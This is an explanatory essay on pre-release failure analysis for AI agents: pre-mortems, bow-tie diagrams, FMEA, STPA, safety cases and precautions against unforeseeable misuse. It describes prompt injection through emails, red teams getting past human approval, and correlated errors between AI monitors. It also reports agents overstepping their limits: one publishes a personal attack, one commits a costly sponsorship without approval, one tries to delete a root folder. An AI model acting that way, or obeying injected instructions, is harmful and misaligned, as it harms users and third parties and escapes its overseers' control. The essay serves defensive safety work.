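Very few researchers have tested whether pre-mortems improve outcomes. The most encouraging result comes from *Premortem light*, in which about 50 army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises. Each team used a short pre-mortem for half of the exercises and its usual way of evaluating plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams made significantly fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one idea, and the course took no longer overall.

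This is useful evidence because the cadets carried out their plans and the researchers counted mistakes. They also compared each team with itself, so differences in ability between teams can't explain the result. But a team in a field exercise learns almost at once whether its plan has worked, while a software project may take a year to fail. In that time, people can forget the list or decide that its suggestions cost too much.

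A study of video-game developers suggests that teams can foresee problems in a pre-mortem and still not act on them. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held pre-mortems early in a year-long project. On average, each team listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, with too many levels or branching storylines. Most teams had thought of ways to deal with these problems, but few simplified their designs.

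Gandhi and colleagues also gave participants a chance to improve their results, for example by doing more research or changing a prediction. People who had done a pre-mortem were no more likely to take it. Lower confidence and a longer list of reasons therefore don't guarantee that anyone will act.

### Trials with AI models

Researchers have also tried the idea on AI models, with results that depend heavily on the task. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, using 100 yes-or-no questions about future events. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

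The models' scores averaged between 0.21 and 0.23. A pre-mortem prompt improved the score by only 0.008, which was not statistically significant, and combining it with other prompts in a second study didn't reliably help either. This is a fair test of whether a pre-mortem makes models better at forecasting, but predicting whether a company will go bankrupt is different from working out why one's own plan might fail, and the models date from 2024.

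Other researchers have tested methods similar to the pre-mortem, with better results. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) had six models write plans for 100 cooking tasks, then used a program to carry out the plans in a simulated kitchen. The program checked for hidden failures that don't stop the cooking, such as chopping salad on a board that has held raw chicken. Depending on the model, between 29 and 56 of the 100 plans contained one. Prompting the models to work through the state of the kitchen before each action reduced hidden failures by up to 72%.

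That is direct evidence of fewer failures, though only in a simulation. But the improvement may not come from imagining the future. Lu and colleagues also had models check a draft plan against a list of common errors, which cut the number of GPT-5.4's plans with hidden failures from 56 to 14. The checklist helped some other models far less, but any structured review may provide much of the benefit.

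The same doubt applies to a method that its inventors call premortem reasoning. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) made models list possible harms and their consequences before answering. In simulated companies where a model was under pressure to act against its employer, this prompt reduced harmful actions by the small model Qwen-3-8B from 7% of trials to 2%. Ordinary safety training, without the list of harms, also reduced them to 2%. The prompt asked about potential harms and didn't tell the model that it had already failed, so the experiment doesn't test Klein's first explanation.

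In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents criticise their own plans before acting, using a short list of errors from earlier attempts at other tasks, such as failing to check an answer against every condition in the question. These agents completed more tasks than those using rival methods, but they could also change their plans midway, which probably accounts for some of the gain. Wang and colleagues warn that without such a list, criticism of a plan can become too speculative. Human teams could likewise bring records of real failures to a pre-mortem, and EFCOG already suggests using case histories of failed projects.

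### Misuse and ritual

Klein has complained that people misuse the method. Capital Allocators' podcast episode for investors, *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, features *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid: The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street*, a paper Klein wrote with two former investors, Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson. Klein's 2007 article suggests one way to weaken the method. If the leader of a pre-mortem asks what might go wrong, as in an ordinary critique, instead of what did go wrong, the exercise loses the assumed failure, its most distinctive part.

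A team can also follow every step and change nothing. Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026), a guide to using the exercise with AI tools, calls the result "cargo-cult comfort", meaning that people copy the form of a method and feel safer for it. For each main cause of failure, the guide recommends agreeing in advance on an early warning sign, a response, a person in charge and a condition for stopping the project. Nobody seems to have tested whether these additions reduce failures, but they address the problem that Roose and colleagues observed. If a game studio had agreed to cut two levels unless the first was finished by March, it would have made that decision before it became too attached to the full design.

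EFCOG advises holding a pre-mortem once people know enough about the project to criticise it but before they commit to a course they can't reverse. Managers who hold one the week before release and refuse to move the date can say they looked for failures, but they leave the team little chance to fix any.

A team that wrote "the agent deletes customers' files" in a pre-mortem in March can't claim in October that nobody could have foreseen it. Some companies may therefore prefer to keep their lists vague or skip pre-mortems. That might spare them an embarrassing document, but not knowing about a problem would be a poor excuse if they could have found it in an afternoon.

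## How is an agent's failure analysed before release?

A pre-mortem leaves a team with a list. Someone still has to work out how each failure could happen, how often it would, and what would stop it. Suppose a software team is about to release an agent to its company's accounts office, where it will read email and pay 400 invoices a month. (The agent is imaginary, and so are its figures.) The team members imagine that six months have passed and the agent has been a disaster, and they write down why:

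- The agent paid a forged invoice.
- It paid a bill twice because the supplier had sent a reminder.
- It read a European invoice for €1.250 as one euro and a quarter.
- It obeyed an instruction that a stranger had hidden in an email.
- It overlooked a genuine invoice, and the supplier stopped delivering.
- The manager who approved payments had stopped reading them.

The team can't tell from this list which problems to fix first, or how.

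### A bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram has one unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The team then adds safeguards on the left to make the event less likely and on the right to limit the damage. For the invoice agent, the event could be a payment to the wrong account or for the wrong amount. The table shows the diagram from left to right.

| Part of the diagram | What happens | Safeguard |
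|---|---|---|
| Cause | A forged invoice carries a fraudster's bank details | The payment system accepts only accounts in the supplier file |
| Cause | A reminder looks like a new bill | The system rejects repeated invoice numbers |
| Cause | The agent misreads an amount | The system compares the amount with the purchase order |
| **Event** | **The agent sends money to the wrong account or in the wrong amount** | |
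| Consequence | The company can't get the money back | The bank holds each payment for 24 hours |
| Consequence | The mistake repeats for weeks | An accountant compares payments with orders every day |
| Consequence | The real supplier goes unpaid | Staff can make an urgent payment by hand |

If the team had written "a manager approves the payment" beside all three causes, the diagram would have shown that one inattentive manager could let all of them through. The diagram also leaves out the overlooked invoice from the pre-mortem, because failing to pay is a different event and needs its own diagram.

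### From two wrong payments to 25

The team tests the agent on 2,000 old invoices, and it gets 10 wrong. That error rate of 0.5% would mean two wrong payments a month. A second AI model then compares each payment with the invoice before the money leaves, and it catches eight of the ten mistakes. If it keeps catching 80%, about five wrong payments a year will get through.

Both rates are uncertain. Ten mistakes in 2,000 tests are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.24% to 0.92%, or between one and nearly four wrong payments a month. The second model's 80% catch rate is much less certain because it is based on only ten mistakes, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 44% or as high as 97%. The team can easily narrow this range by planting 200 wrong payments in the test. If the second model caught 160 of them, the plausible range would be about 74% to 85%.

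The calculation has a bigger problem that more testing of this sort won't fix. It treats each mistake as independent of the others. Suppose a fraudster gets an invoice template that 25 of the company's suppliers use, and sends one forged invoice in each supplier's name with new bank details. If the agent takes the account number from the invoice and accepts one forgery, it will probably accept all 25. The second model catches none of them, because it compares each payment with the same forged invoice that the account number came from.

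The company then makes 25 wrong payments in a month when it expected 0.4. Even if this happened only once in five years, it would add an average of 0.42 wrong payments a month, slightly more than all the ordinary mistakes that get past the check.

Adding another model as a further check would help less than one might hope, even with ordinary mistakes. If each of two checks misses 20% of mistakes, and they do so independently, both will miss 4%. If they tend to miss the same ones, the chance that both miss a mistake is

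$$m^2 + \varphi\, m(1-m)$$

where $m$ is the rate at which each check misses mistakes and $\varphi$ is the correlation between them (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always miss the same ones). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39 on the main dataset. At that correlation, two checks would both miss about 10% of mistakes, so 0.2 wrong payments a month would get through instead of 0.08.

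Kohli calculated that the nine models together gave only about as much information as two independent ones, and that adding more similar models could never raise this above about 2.6. Choosing better models may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. A vote can also be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 90%.

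None of these studies involved invoices, and the correlation in an accounts office might be lower. But a team should measure how often both models miss the same mistake before counting the second as an independent check. With the forged template, the correlation would be close to 1. A better check would use information that the fraudster didn't write, such as a list of account numbers that staff have confirmed by telephone.

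### Scoring each failure

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a system part by part. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), the team identifies how each part could fail, what would cause the failure, what effects it would have, and what could prevent or limit it. Teams commonly score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

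Multiplying the three scores can badly mislead a team. A double payment might score 3 for severity, 8 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, while a forged invoice might score 8, 3 and 8. Both come to 192, although the first is a nuisance and the second could be a serious loss. If the team then raises both severity scores by one, the double payment rises to 256 but the forged invoice only to 216. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, use the same numbers to explain why the method is mathematically unsound. The scores only rank failures, so a severity of 8 doesn't mean twice the harm of a 4, and the product of such scores has no clear meaning.

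Shebl and colleagues also compared two hospital teams' analyses with real incidents. Each team had analysed how staff prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics. Over three years, the hospitals' database recorded 22 relevant incidents, and 13 were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, which the teams had overlooked while considering how a dose could go wrong. The invoice team could easily make the same mistake by studying wrong payments and forgetting unpaid bills.

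Twenty-two incidents is a small sample, and hospital staff don't report everything, but other hospital studies also give reasons for caution. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy, individual scorers differed by more than five points on at least one scale for half of the 34 failures they assessed. During the six-month trial in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 analyses, completed eight and dropped seven for lack of time.

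FMEA is still a good way to make a team look at every part of a system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts it to AI by adding failures that come from tools, staff, attackers and poor management as well as from the model. The invoice team might then notice that the agent would stop working if the bank changed its file format, or that nobody in the accounts office knows whom to call if the agent stops. The team would do better to discuss the three scores separately than to rely on their product.

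### When every part works

Some failures happen even though each part of the system does what its designers intended. Suppose the team adopts the first safeguard in the bow-tie, so that the payment system accepts only accounts in the supplier file. Another program updates that file by reading suppliers' emails about changes of bank. A fraudster emails a new account number in a supplier's name, and the program adds it to the file. The agent then pays the fraudster, and the payment system accepts the payment because the account is in the file.

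Engineers can look for failures of this kind with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes five steps. The team decides which losses it wants to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive. It identifies how each control action could be unsafe, works out why that might happen, and writes requirements to prevent it. In the invoice team's diagram, an arrow would run from the email inbox to the supplier file with no person or rule in between.

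*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the four ways a control action can become unsafe. The table applies them to the action "pay this invoice".

| How the action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when they should | A genuine bill stays unpaid, and the supplier stops delivering |
| Someone takes it when they shouldn't | The agent pays a forged invoice |
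| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent pays before the warehouse has confirmed delivery |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | A monthly payment continues after the contract has ended |

The first row would have prompted the hospital teams to think about missed doses. The team should ask the same questions about people's actions. An accountant who can suspend the agent might not do so because the alert arrives on a Saturday, or might suspend it only after the money has left. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies timing as a particular difficulty, because an AI system can act much faster than the person supposed to control it. The agent could pay all 25 forged invoices before the accountant reads the first alert.

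Mylius found that the leading AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic method for finding hazards. STPA doesn't have to take much engineering time. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used it to find defects in an existing service. Google judged that an analysis at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is encouraging, but Google made this judgement after the incidents had happened, when it is easier to see what an analysis would have prevented.

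*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published example to the invoice agent. In the example, an agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar and emails the people affected. When the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting, the agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague why. No attacker is involved, and the calendar and email tools work properly.

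Doshi and colleagues start by asking what the user and the other people at the meeting value, and treat the opposite of each value as a loss. They turn the user's wish for privacy into a requirement that emails contain only essential details. They then make this requirement precise enough for a computer to enforce by forbidding any email that includes data private to someone other than its recipient. Software outside the agent would enforce such rules by blocking some actions, requiring others, allowing safe ones without confirmation, and asking the user about the rest.

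For invoices, this software could block any payment to an account that appears only in an email, and require a ledger entry after every payment. It could allow small payments that match an order and refer everything else to a person. The accountant would then see perhaps 20 requests a month instead of 400, which might be few enough to read.

Doshi and colleagues checked their rules in a mathematical model of the calendar agent. An automatic search quickly found ways for private data to leak when the model lacked the rules, but found none once they were added. This is stronger evidence than a good test score, because the search covered every sequence of actions up to a certain length. But they had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, because the software would let the agent email the medical appointment to everyone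 if someone had labelled it "public".

### Lists of known failures

A team can also start from other people's failures. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes how the company's red team, which attacks its systems to find weaknesses, sorted agent failures into a list of types. The team began with failures it had found in Microsoft's own agents, then consulted groups across the company and interviewed outside developers. The list separates security failures, such as an attacker changing what an agent is trying to do, from safety failures, such as an agent serving some users worse than others. It also distinguishes failures unique to agents from older ones, such as invented facts, that matter more when an AI system can act. According to the abstract of Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the list came from a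 failure mode and effects analysis.

OWASP (2025), a community that publishes security guidance, released a top ten for agents that December, with input from more than 100 people and organisations. The ten categories, which Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025) reported, are:

- hijacking of an agent's goal
- misuse of its tools
- abuse of its identity and privileges
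- weaknesses in components from suppliers
- unexpected execution of code
- poisoning of its memory or context
- insecure communication between agents
- failures that cascade from one system to another
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

OWASP covers the invoice team's forged invoices and hidden instructions but not its misread decimal point, because its concern is security. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) is a better source for ordinary defects. It draws on 13,602 resolved problem reports and code changes from 40 widely used software projects for building agents, and analyses 385 faults in detail. The collection includes only faults that someone had noticed. Failures rarely stayed within one component, which is a good reason to use STPA as well as FMEA.

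Lists like these go out of date quickly. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after a year of attacks on working agents. Some refine older entries, but others were largely new, such as attacks that give an agent instructions through images or tiny text on a screen. In another of the seven, an attacker plants information early in a long session to influence the agent's later decisions, and no single step looks suspicious. For example, an email might tell the invoice agent on Monday that a supplier is changing banks, with an ordinary-looking invoice following on Tuesday. The red team also found that it could often get around human approval, so approval should not be the only safeguard.

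Microsoft calls its list of agent failures "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". It tells developers to ask, for each category, whether the failure could happen in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a safeguard that would detect or prevent it. Teams should be more careful about borrowing severity ratings, because severity depends on where the agent is used. An agent that misreads a number does far more harm in a payment system than in a recipe app. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of many agent failures, but states that the ratings are its authors' own illustrative judgements.

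### Arguing that an agent is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

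*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. The invoice team might claim that its agent is acceptably safe to pay bills of up to $2,000 from existing suppliers. Its evidence might be that the agent refused all 300 forged invoices in a test. The argument would be the team's reasons for thinking those 300 resemble what a real fraudster would send. If the team wrote all 300 from one template, they may amount to little more than one test. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for AI safety cases for going straight from claims to evidence without an argument.

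The team might prefer to claim that the agent is no worse than the clerk who used to pay the bills. Lee, Zhu and colleagues examine a similar claim in a government pilot, in which an AI system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of two people who scored bids for contracts. Nobody could say what the correct scores were, so the safety case had to show that a person and an AI system together did at least as well as two people. Such comparisons are often the only practical option, but they can miss dangers that don't show up in an average. A clerk and an agent might both get 0.5% of invoices wrong, but the clerk would probably become suspicious if 25 suppliers changed banks in the same week, and the agent might not.

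More broadly, Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers tend to write safety cases once a system is finished, to justify releasing it. They point out that aviation engineers judge an aircraft's safety by the decisions they made throughout its design as well as by its tests. For the invoice agent, the most important decision was whether a program that reads strangers' emails should be able to change the supplier file. A team that first considers this a week before release will probably add a warning message instead of redesigning the system.

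### Conditions for release

An analysis is useful only if its findings can stop or change a release. The invoice team can turn each serious finding into a release condition with a threshold, a person responsible for it, and a consequence if it isn't met.

| Finding | Condition for release | Owner | If the agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters can redirect payments | The payment system blocks all 300 test payments to unconfirmed accounts, including 50 that follow a forged change of bank | Payments engineer | The agent may draft payments but not send them |
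| The agent makes ordinary mistakes | It gets no more than 10 of 2,000 old invoices wrong | Engineer responsible for the model | The team restricts it to simpler invoices and repeats the test |
| The second model misses mistakes | It catches at least 160 of 200 planted errors | A tester from another team | A person checks every payment |
| Losses could mount before anyone reacts | In an unannounced weekend drill, staff suspend the agent within 15 minutes | Head of accounts | The agent runs only in office hours |

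The team should choose the thresholds before it sees the results. Otherwise, a team whose agent gets 14 invoices wrong may set the limit at 15 so that the agent passes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues also want developers to declare in advance how they will combine several thresholds into one decision.

Someone must also decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Feakins and colleagues explain that established safety practice gives this decision to a "risk owner". British regulation requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so the owner can stop only when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. For the invoice agent, the head of accounts is a better risk owner than the engineer who trained the model, because the head of accounts can pay for another safeguard. The engineer's duty is to make sure the head of accounts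 knows about the forged template as well as the 0.4 wrong payments a month.

The conditions should apply again whenever the agent changes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive a general rule that safeguards must match what the model can do, and that operators must strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model if its capabilities exceed them. For example, a team that installs a more capable model in March can't rely on January's tests of the old one.

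### Thirty-five developers at IBM

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams who had all worked on reducing the risks of agents they were building. Before the interview, each developer chose the three principles, such as privacy or reliability, that most concerned them about their product, and rated how relevant various risks were to it. During the hour-long interview, they discussed those principles, ranked five of the relevant risks, and drew a bow-tie diagram for one risk that their team had tried to reduce.

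The developers' main concerns fell into ten groups.

| Risk | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate results | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of personal information or intellectual property | 14 |
| Attacks on, or damage to, connected tools and data | 10 |
| Breaking the rules set for the agent | 8 |
| Behaviour that is hard to reproduce | 8 |
| Unclear responsibility for the agent's actions | 8 |
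| Errors that build up across components | 7 |
| Delays that build up across components | 4 |
| Unauthorised use | 3 |

One developer's agent had already tried to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all the computer's files. Another developer said the written rules for an agent were "not really constraints" because the agent could break them.

When the developers ranked risks, they mostly considered whether their product would succeed. Fourteen mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether people would use it, 12 the severity of failures in live use, 11 compliance with regulations, and nine the concerns of clients or the business. They paid much less attention to wider harms, such as lost jobs. Lee, He and colleagues contrast this with a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, whose main worries about AI included jobs and privacy. The contrast is weaker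 for privacy, since 14 developers worried about leaks, though at least one gave clients' concerns as the reason. The researchers suggest that the usual ways of identifying risks at work gave people few occasions to raise wider harms. They don't conclude that developers were unaware of them.

A bow-tie diagram could reinforce the habit of considering only the harms caused by failure. If a team puts "the agent pays the wrong account" in the middle, nobody will write "the clerk loses a job" among the consequences on the right, because that happens when the agent works well.

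The most common obstacle, raised by twenty-two developers, was the engineering cost of building safeguards and maintaining them as new attacks appeared. Twelve said that safeguards made the agent less useful, ten that they competed with business priorities, and nine that there wasn't enough time. Fifteen described having limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to fall outside their role. One of them said "I'm the tech guy" and left it to the organisation to deal with failures to reproduce the agent's results.

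Some of those 15 had a point. One team depended on a tool with a security weakness, and the tool's owners didn't consider fixing it a priority. Engineers can't repair another team's code, but they can report the weakness and refuse to connect the agent to the tool. This is also why every condition for release needs a named owner.

The safeguards often worked by making agents less agentic. Fifteen developers limited how far an agent could adapt, for example by giving it a fixed sequence of steps. Eight restricted its tools or surroundings, seven required people to approve or revise its actions, and five gave it easier goals. Lee, He and colleagues see a basic tension in this, because companies add abilities that create risks and then reduce those risks by removing some of the abilities. For many products this may not be much of a loss. An agent that pays a company's bills doesn't need to improvise,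 and Doshi and colleagues prefer agents with narrow tasks because developers can say exactly what would make such agents safe. The tension is more serious for agents meant to handle the unexpected.

Seventeen developers worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, often because another AI model did the checking. One called this "another point of failure". Ten said they lacked good ways to assess risks, partly because nobody could supply reliable correct answers to test against.

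These accounts come from people at one company, where three of the researchers who analysed the interviews also worked at the time. Everyone interviewed already had experience of reducing risks, so developers elsewhere may well do less. The counts show only who raised a subject, and someone who didn't mention lost jobs may still care about them. The study is most useful as evidence of what hinders this work, but it can't establish how common each obstacle is across the industry.

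### What a completed form is worth

Every method depends on what the participants know and think worth mentioning. The hospital teams included experienced staff and still left missed doses out of their analyses. The invoice team may never ask the suppliers, who could tell it that fraudsters have been copying their invoices for years. Nobody will think of some failures before release, however many methods the team uses.

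A fully completed form can also be inaccurate. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm a decision already made. A careful team and a careless one can both produce a table with every box filled and every risk rated "low", and the careless team's table may even look better because people who search harder find more problems.

A long failure analysis used to show at least that people had spent time on it, but AI can now produce one with little effort. According to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), language models can draft the failures, causes and effects for an FMEA, but they score them inconsistently and a person needs to check the results. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that writes hazard analyses, and finds hazards in the tool itself. For example, the tool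 might email a report that still contains known errors, or an attacker might alter the description of a system to steer the analysis. A model that drafts the analysis may also miss the same problems as the model inside the agent.

Reviewers of a completed analysis should therefore ask what the team did because of it. Useful evidence includes a test that the agent failed, a permission that the team removed, or a release date that moved. If nothing about the agent changed between the first draft and the release, the team probably didn't use the analysis, although the agent's design may already have been perfect. For the invoice agent, the most convincing evidence would be a dated note showing that a tester redirected a payment with a single email in May, and that by June someone had to telephone the supplier before any email could change the supplier file.

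## What is owed when misuse cannot be predicted?

The invoice team could test for forged invoices because fraudsters have been sending them for years. Other kinds of misuse have no history, so they won't be on any list of failures. An honest builder has to admit this, but it is also easy to use as an excuse. A builder who says "nobody could have predicted that" may be right about the details and still have known at release that something like it would happen.

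### What a careful builder would expect

A team has foreseen a misuse if one of its members has thought of it, perhaps in a pre-mortem. If the team then releases the agent without a safeguard, it has chosen to accept the risk and should be able to say why.

Other misuse is reasonably foreseeable, meaning that a careful builder would have expected it even if the actual builder didn't. The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page that reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act, describes it as use outside the system's intended purpose that could result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other software, including AI. The definition is partly circular because it defines foreseeable misuse by foreseeable behaviour. But it doesn't require malice, so it covers a tired clerk who lets an agent approve its own payments. It also makes builders consider other machines,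 which matters for an agent that takes messages from other companies' agents.

Under the Act, the intended purpose is whatever the provider says it is, in advertisements as well as manuals. A company that sells an agent as able to do "anything" therefore can't easily dismiss a customer's use of it as misuse.

The Act makes providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, watch for misuse they did not foresee. Article 9 requires them to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse and any other risks that appear in monitoring data after release. The EU has since postponed the start dates of its high-risk rules, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

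Misuse that nobody could have predicted is probably rarer than builders suggest. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of an open-source project, reported that an autonomous coding agent had written and published a personal attack on him after the project rejected its code. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts that the agent's operator had reportedly let it find bugs, propose changes, reply to comments and write a blog, and hadn't read the post before it was published. Probably nobody had predicted this specific attack, but plenty of people could have predicted that an agent with a blog would sooner or later publish something damaging about a real person.

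Whether a misuse was foreseeable thus depends on how specifically one describes it. Any misuse is foreseeable if the description is vague enough, but almost none is foreseeable in full detail. The most useful level of detail is the one at which a safeguard would work. For example, requiring a person to read every post before publication would have given someone the chance to stop the attack on Shambaugh, even if nobody had predicted why an agent might write such a post. Yao reports a similar argument from legal scholars, who think courts could ask whether a class of failures was foreseeable, rather than the particular failure. Yao accepts that this establishes some duty of care, but doubts that it can settle how to divide the fault between a builder and a user.

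### Knowing that, without knowing which

Suppose a builder thinks of 100 ways people might misuse an agent and gives each a 3% chance of happening in the first year. Each one is unlikely, but if they are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.97 to the 100th power, or about 5%. The builder should expect about three of them to happen, without knowing which.

Misuse also becomes more likely as the number of users grows. If one person in 100,000 would use an agent to harm somebody, an agent with 100 users will almost certainly have no such user, but an agent with 500,000 users has a 99% chance of having at least one.

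These figures are invented. Real misuses tend to cluster, as an agent's mistakes do, because one new way around the agent's rules can make dozens of misuses possible in the same week. So a first year with little misuse is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

A builder who can't predict every misuse of an agent can still list everything the agent is able to do, because its permissions are a finite list that the builder wrote. An agent limited to spending $50 a day can't waste more than that of its owner's money each day, whether the cause is a fraudster, a misread price or something nobody has thought of.

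Someone who finds a new way to misuse an agent can repeat it thousands of times overnight and tell others how. The builder can often prevent the repetition, for example with a software update. Makers of kitchen knives also know that someone will misuse one, and few people blame them for selling knives, but one knife can hurt only a few people, its dangers have hardly changed in centuries, and its maker has no control over it after the sale.

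### Early ignorance, late control and luck

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that people can easily change a technology early on, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. For example, if ten shops use an agent to answer customers, its builder needs only an afternoon to remove its ability to issue refunds. If 50,000 shops use it and have dismissed the staff who used to handle refunds, the same change could leave millions of customers waiting for their money.

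Collingridge recommended decisions that people could easily correct once they turned out to be wrong, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve this problem. Builders who run an agent on their own servers are unusually well placed to follow that advice, because they can change every copy at once. They lose that advantage as soon as they publish the agent for others to download.

Luck affects how people judge a builder after release. Thomas Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) discusses equally careless drivers. One gets home safely, while a child runs into the road in front of another and dies. People blame the second driver far more, although neither driver controlled where the child was. Suppose two firms release the same agent with the same excessive permissions, and a stalker happens to choose the first firm's product. Philosophers disagree about whether the first firm is more to blame.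 It probably owes more, at least to the victim. But both firms had the same obligations before release, because their situations were identical then.

A firm whose agent does something dangerous but hurts nobody should therefore investigate as if someone had been hurt. The same reasoning applies to careful builders, who can be unlucky, so people who judge a builder after a disaster should ask what the builder could have known and limited at the time.

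### Precautions that need no forecast

Six precautions limit the damage from misuse without anyone having to predict its form. The table applies them to an imaginary agent that runs a shop's social media accounts.

| Precaution | What the builder might do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access at first | Let 1,000 shops use the agent for a month before anyone else | Early users may be friendlier than later ones |
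| Narrow permissions | Let it reply to customers but not write to strangers | Customers ask for more, and the builder wants to please them |
| Reversible actions | Hold each post for ten minutes before it appears | Nobody can make readers forget a post |
| Logs | Record the request and the text that led to each post | Logs contain private data, and someone has to read them |
| A way to withdraw the agent | Keep a switch that stops every copy | It doesn't work on copies that users run themselves |
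| Prompt disclosure | Tell the people affected within days | Early accounts are often incomplete |

Serious misuse may not show up while access to an agent is limited. If 1,000 shops use the agent for a month and nobody seriously misuses it, the rate of serious misuse could still plausibly be as high as three shops in 1,000. At that rate, a million shops would produce 3,000 cases a month.

The logs from this first stage can also help the builder estimate how much is still unknown. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which Good credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a type nobody has seen yet:

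$$P(\text{new type}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of observations so far, and $n_1$ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. Suppose the logs contain 200 attempts at misuse that fall into 40 types, 24 of which appear only once. The next attempt then has about a 12% chance (24 out of 200) of being a new type. A builder could wait for this figure to fall before admitting more users. But the estimate assumes that later users will resemble the early ones, and a serious attacker may well wait for the wide release, when there are more victims.

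Engineers can narrow an agent's permissions without knowing who its users will be. Yao describes a user who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While the user slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The user couldn't pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. If the agent had needed approval before committing to any payment, the user could have refused the sponsorship, and engineers could have added that requirement without predicting that an agent would buy one.

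All of these precautions burden honest users, who are the great majority. A ten-minute delay, for example, hinders a shop that wants to answer a complaint at once. A nervous builder could also use unpredictability to justify almost any restriction, since anything might happen. The agent's permissions again limit how much precaution is justified. An agent that can only rearrange its owner's music library needs very few precautions, however inventive its users are.

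### An agent that anyone can download

Some precautions stop working when the builder gives the agent away. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. According to Yao, it runs on a schedule, keeps a memory between sessions, and sends messages for its user through services such as WhatsApp, Slack and Discord.

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, reminded users in *Introducing OpenClaw* (January 2026) that the industry had yet to solve prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads. The project's security guide warned that no setup was perfectly secure, and Steinberger advised most people without technical skills not to install OpenClaw.

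This was a good example of the third duty. Steinberger named a class of failures and admitted that nobody could yet prevent them. But a warning reaches only the people who install the agent. An agent running on what Yao calls an "OpenClaw-style setup" attacked Shambaugh, who hadn't installed anything.

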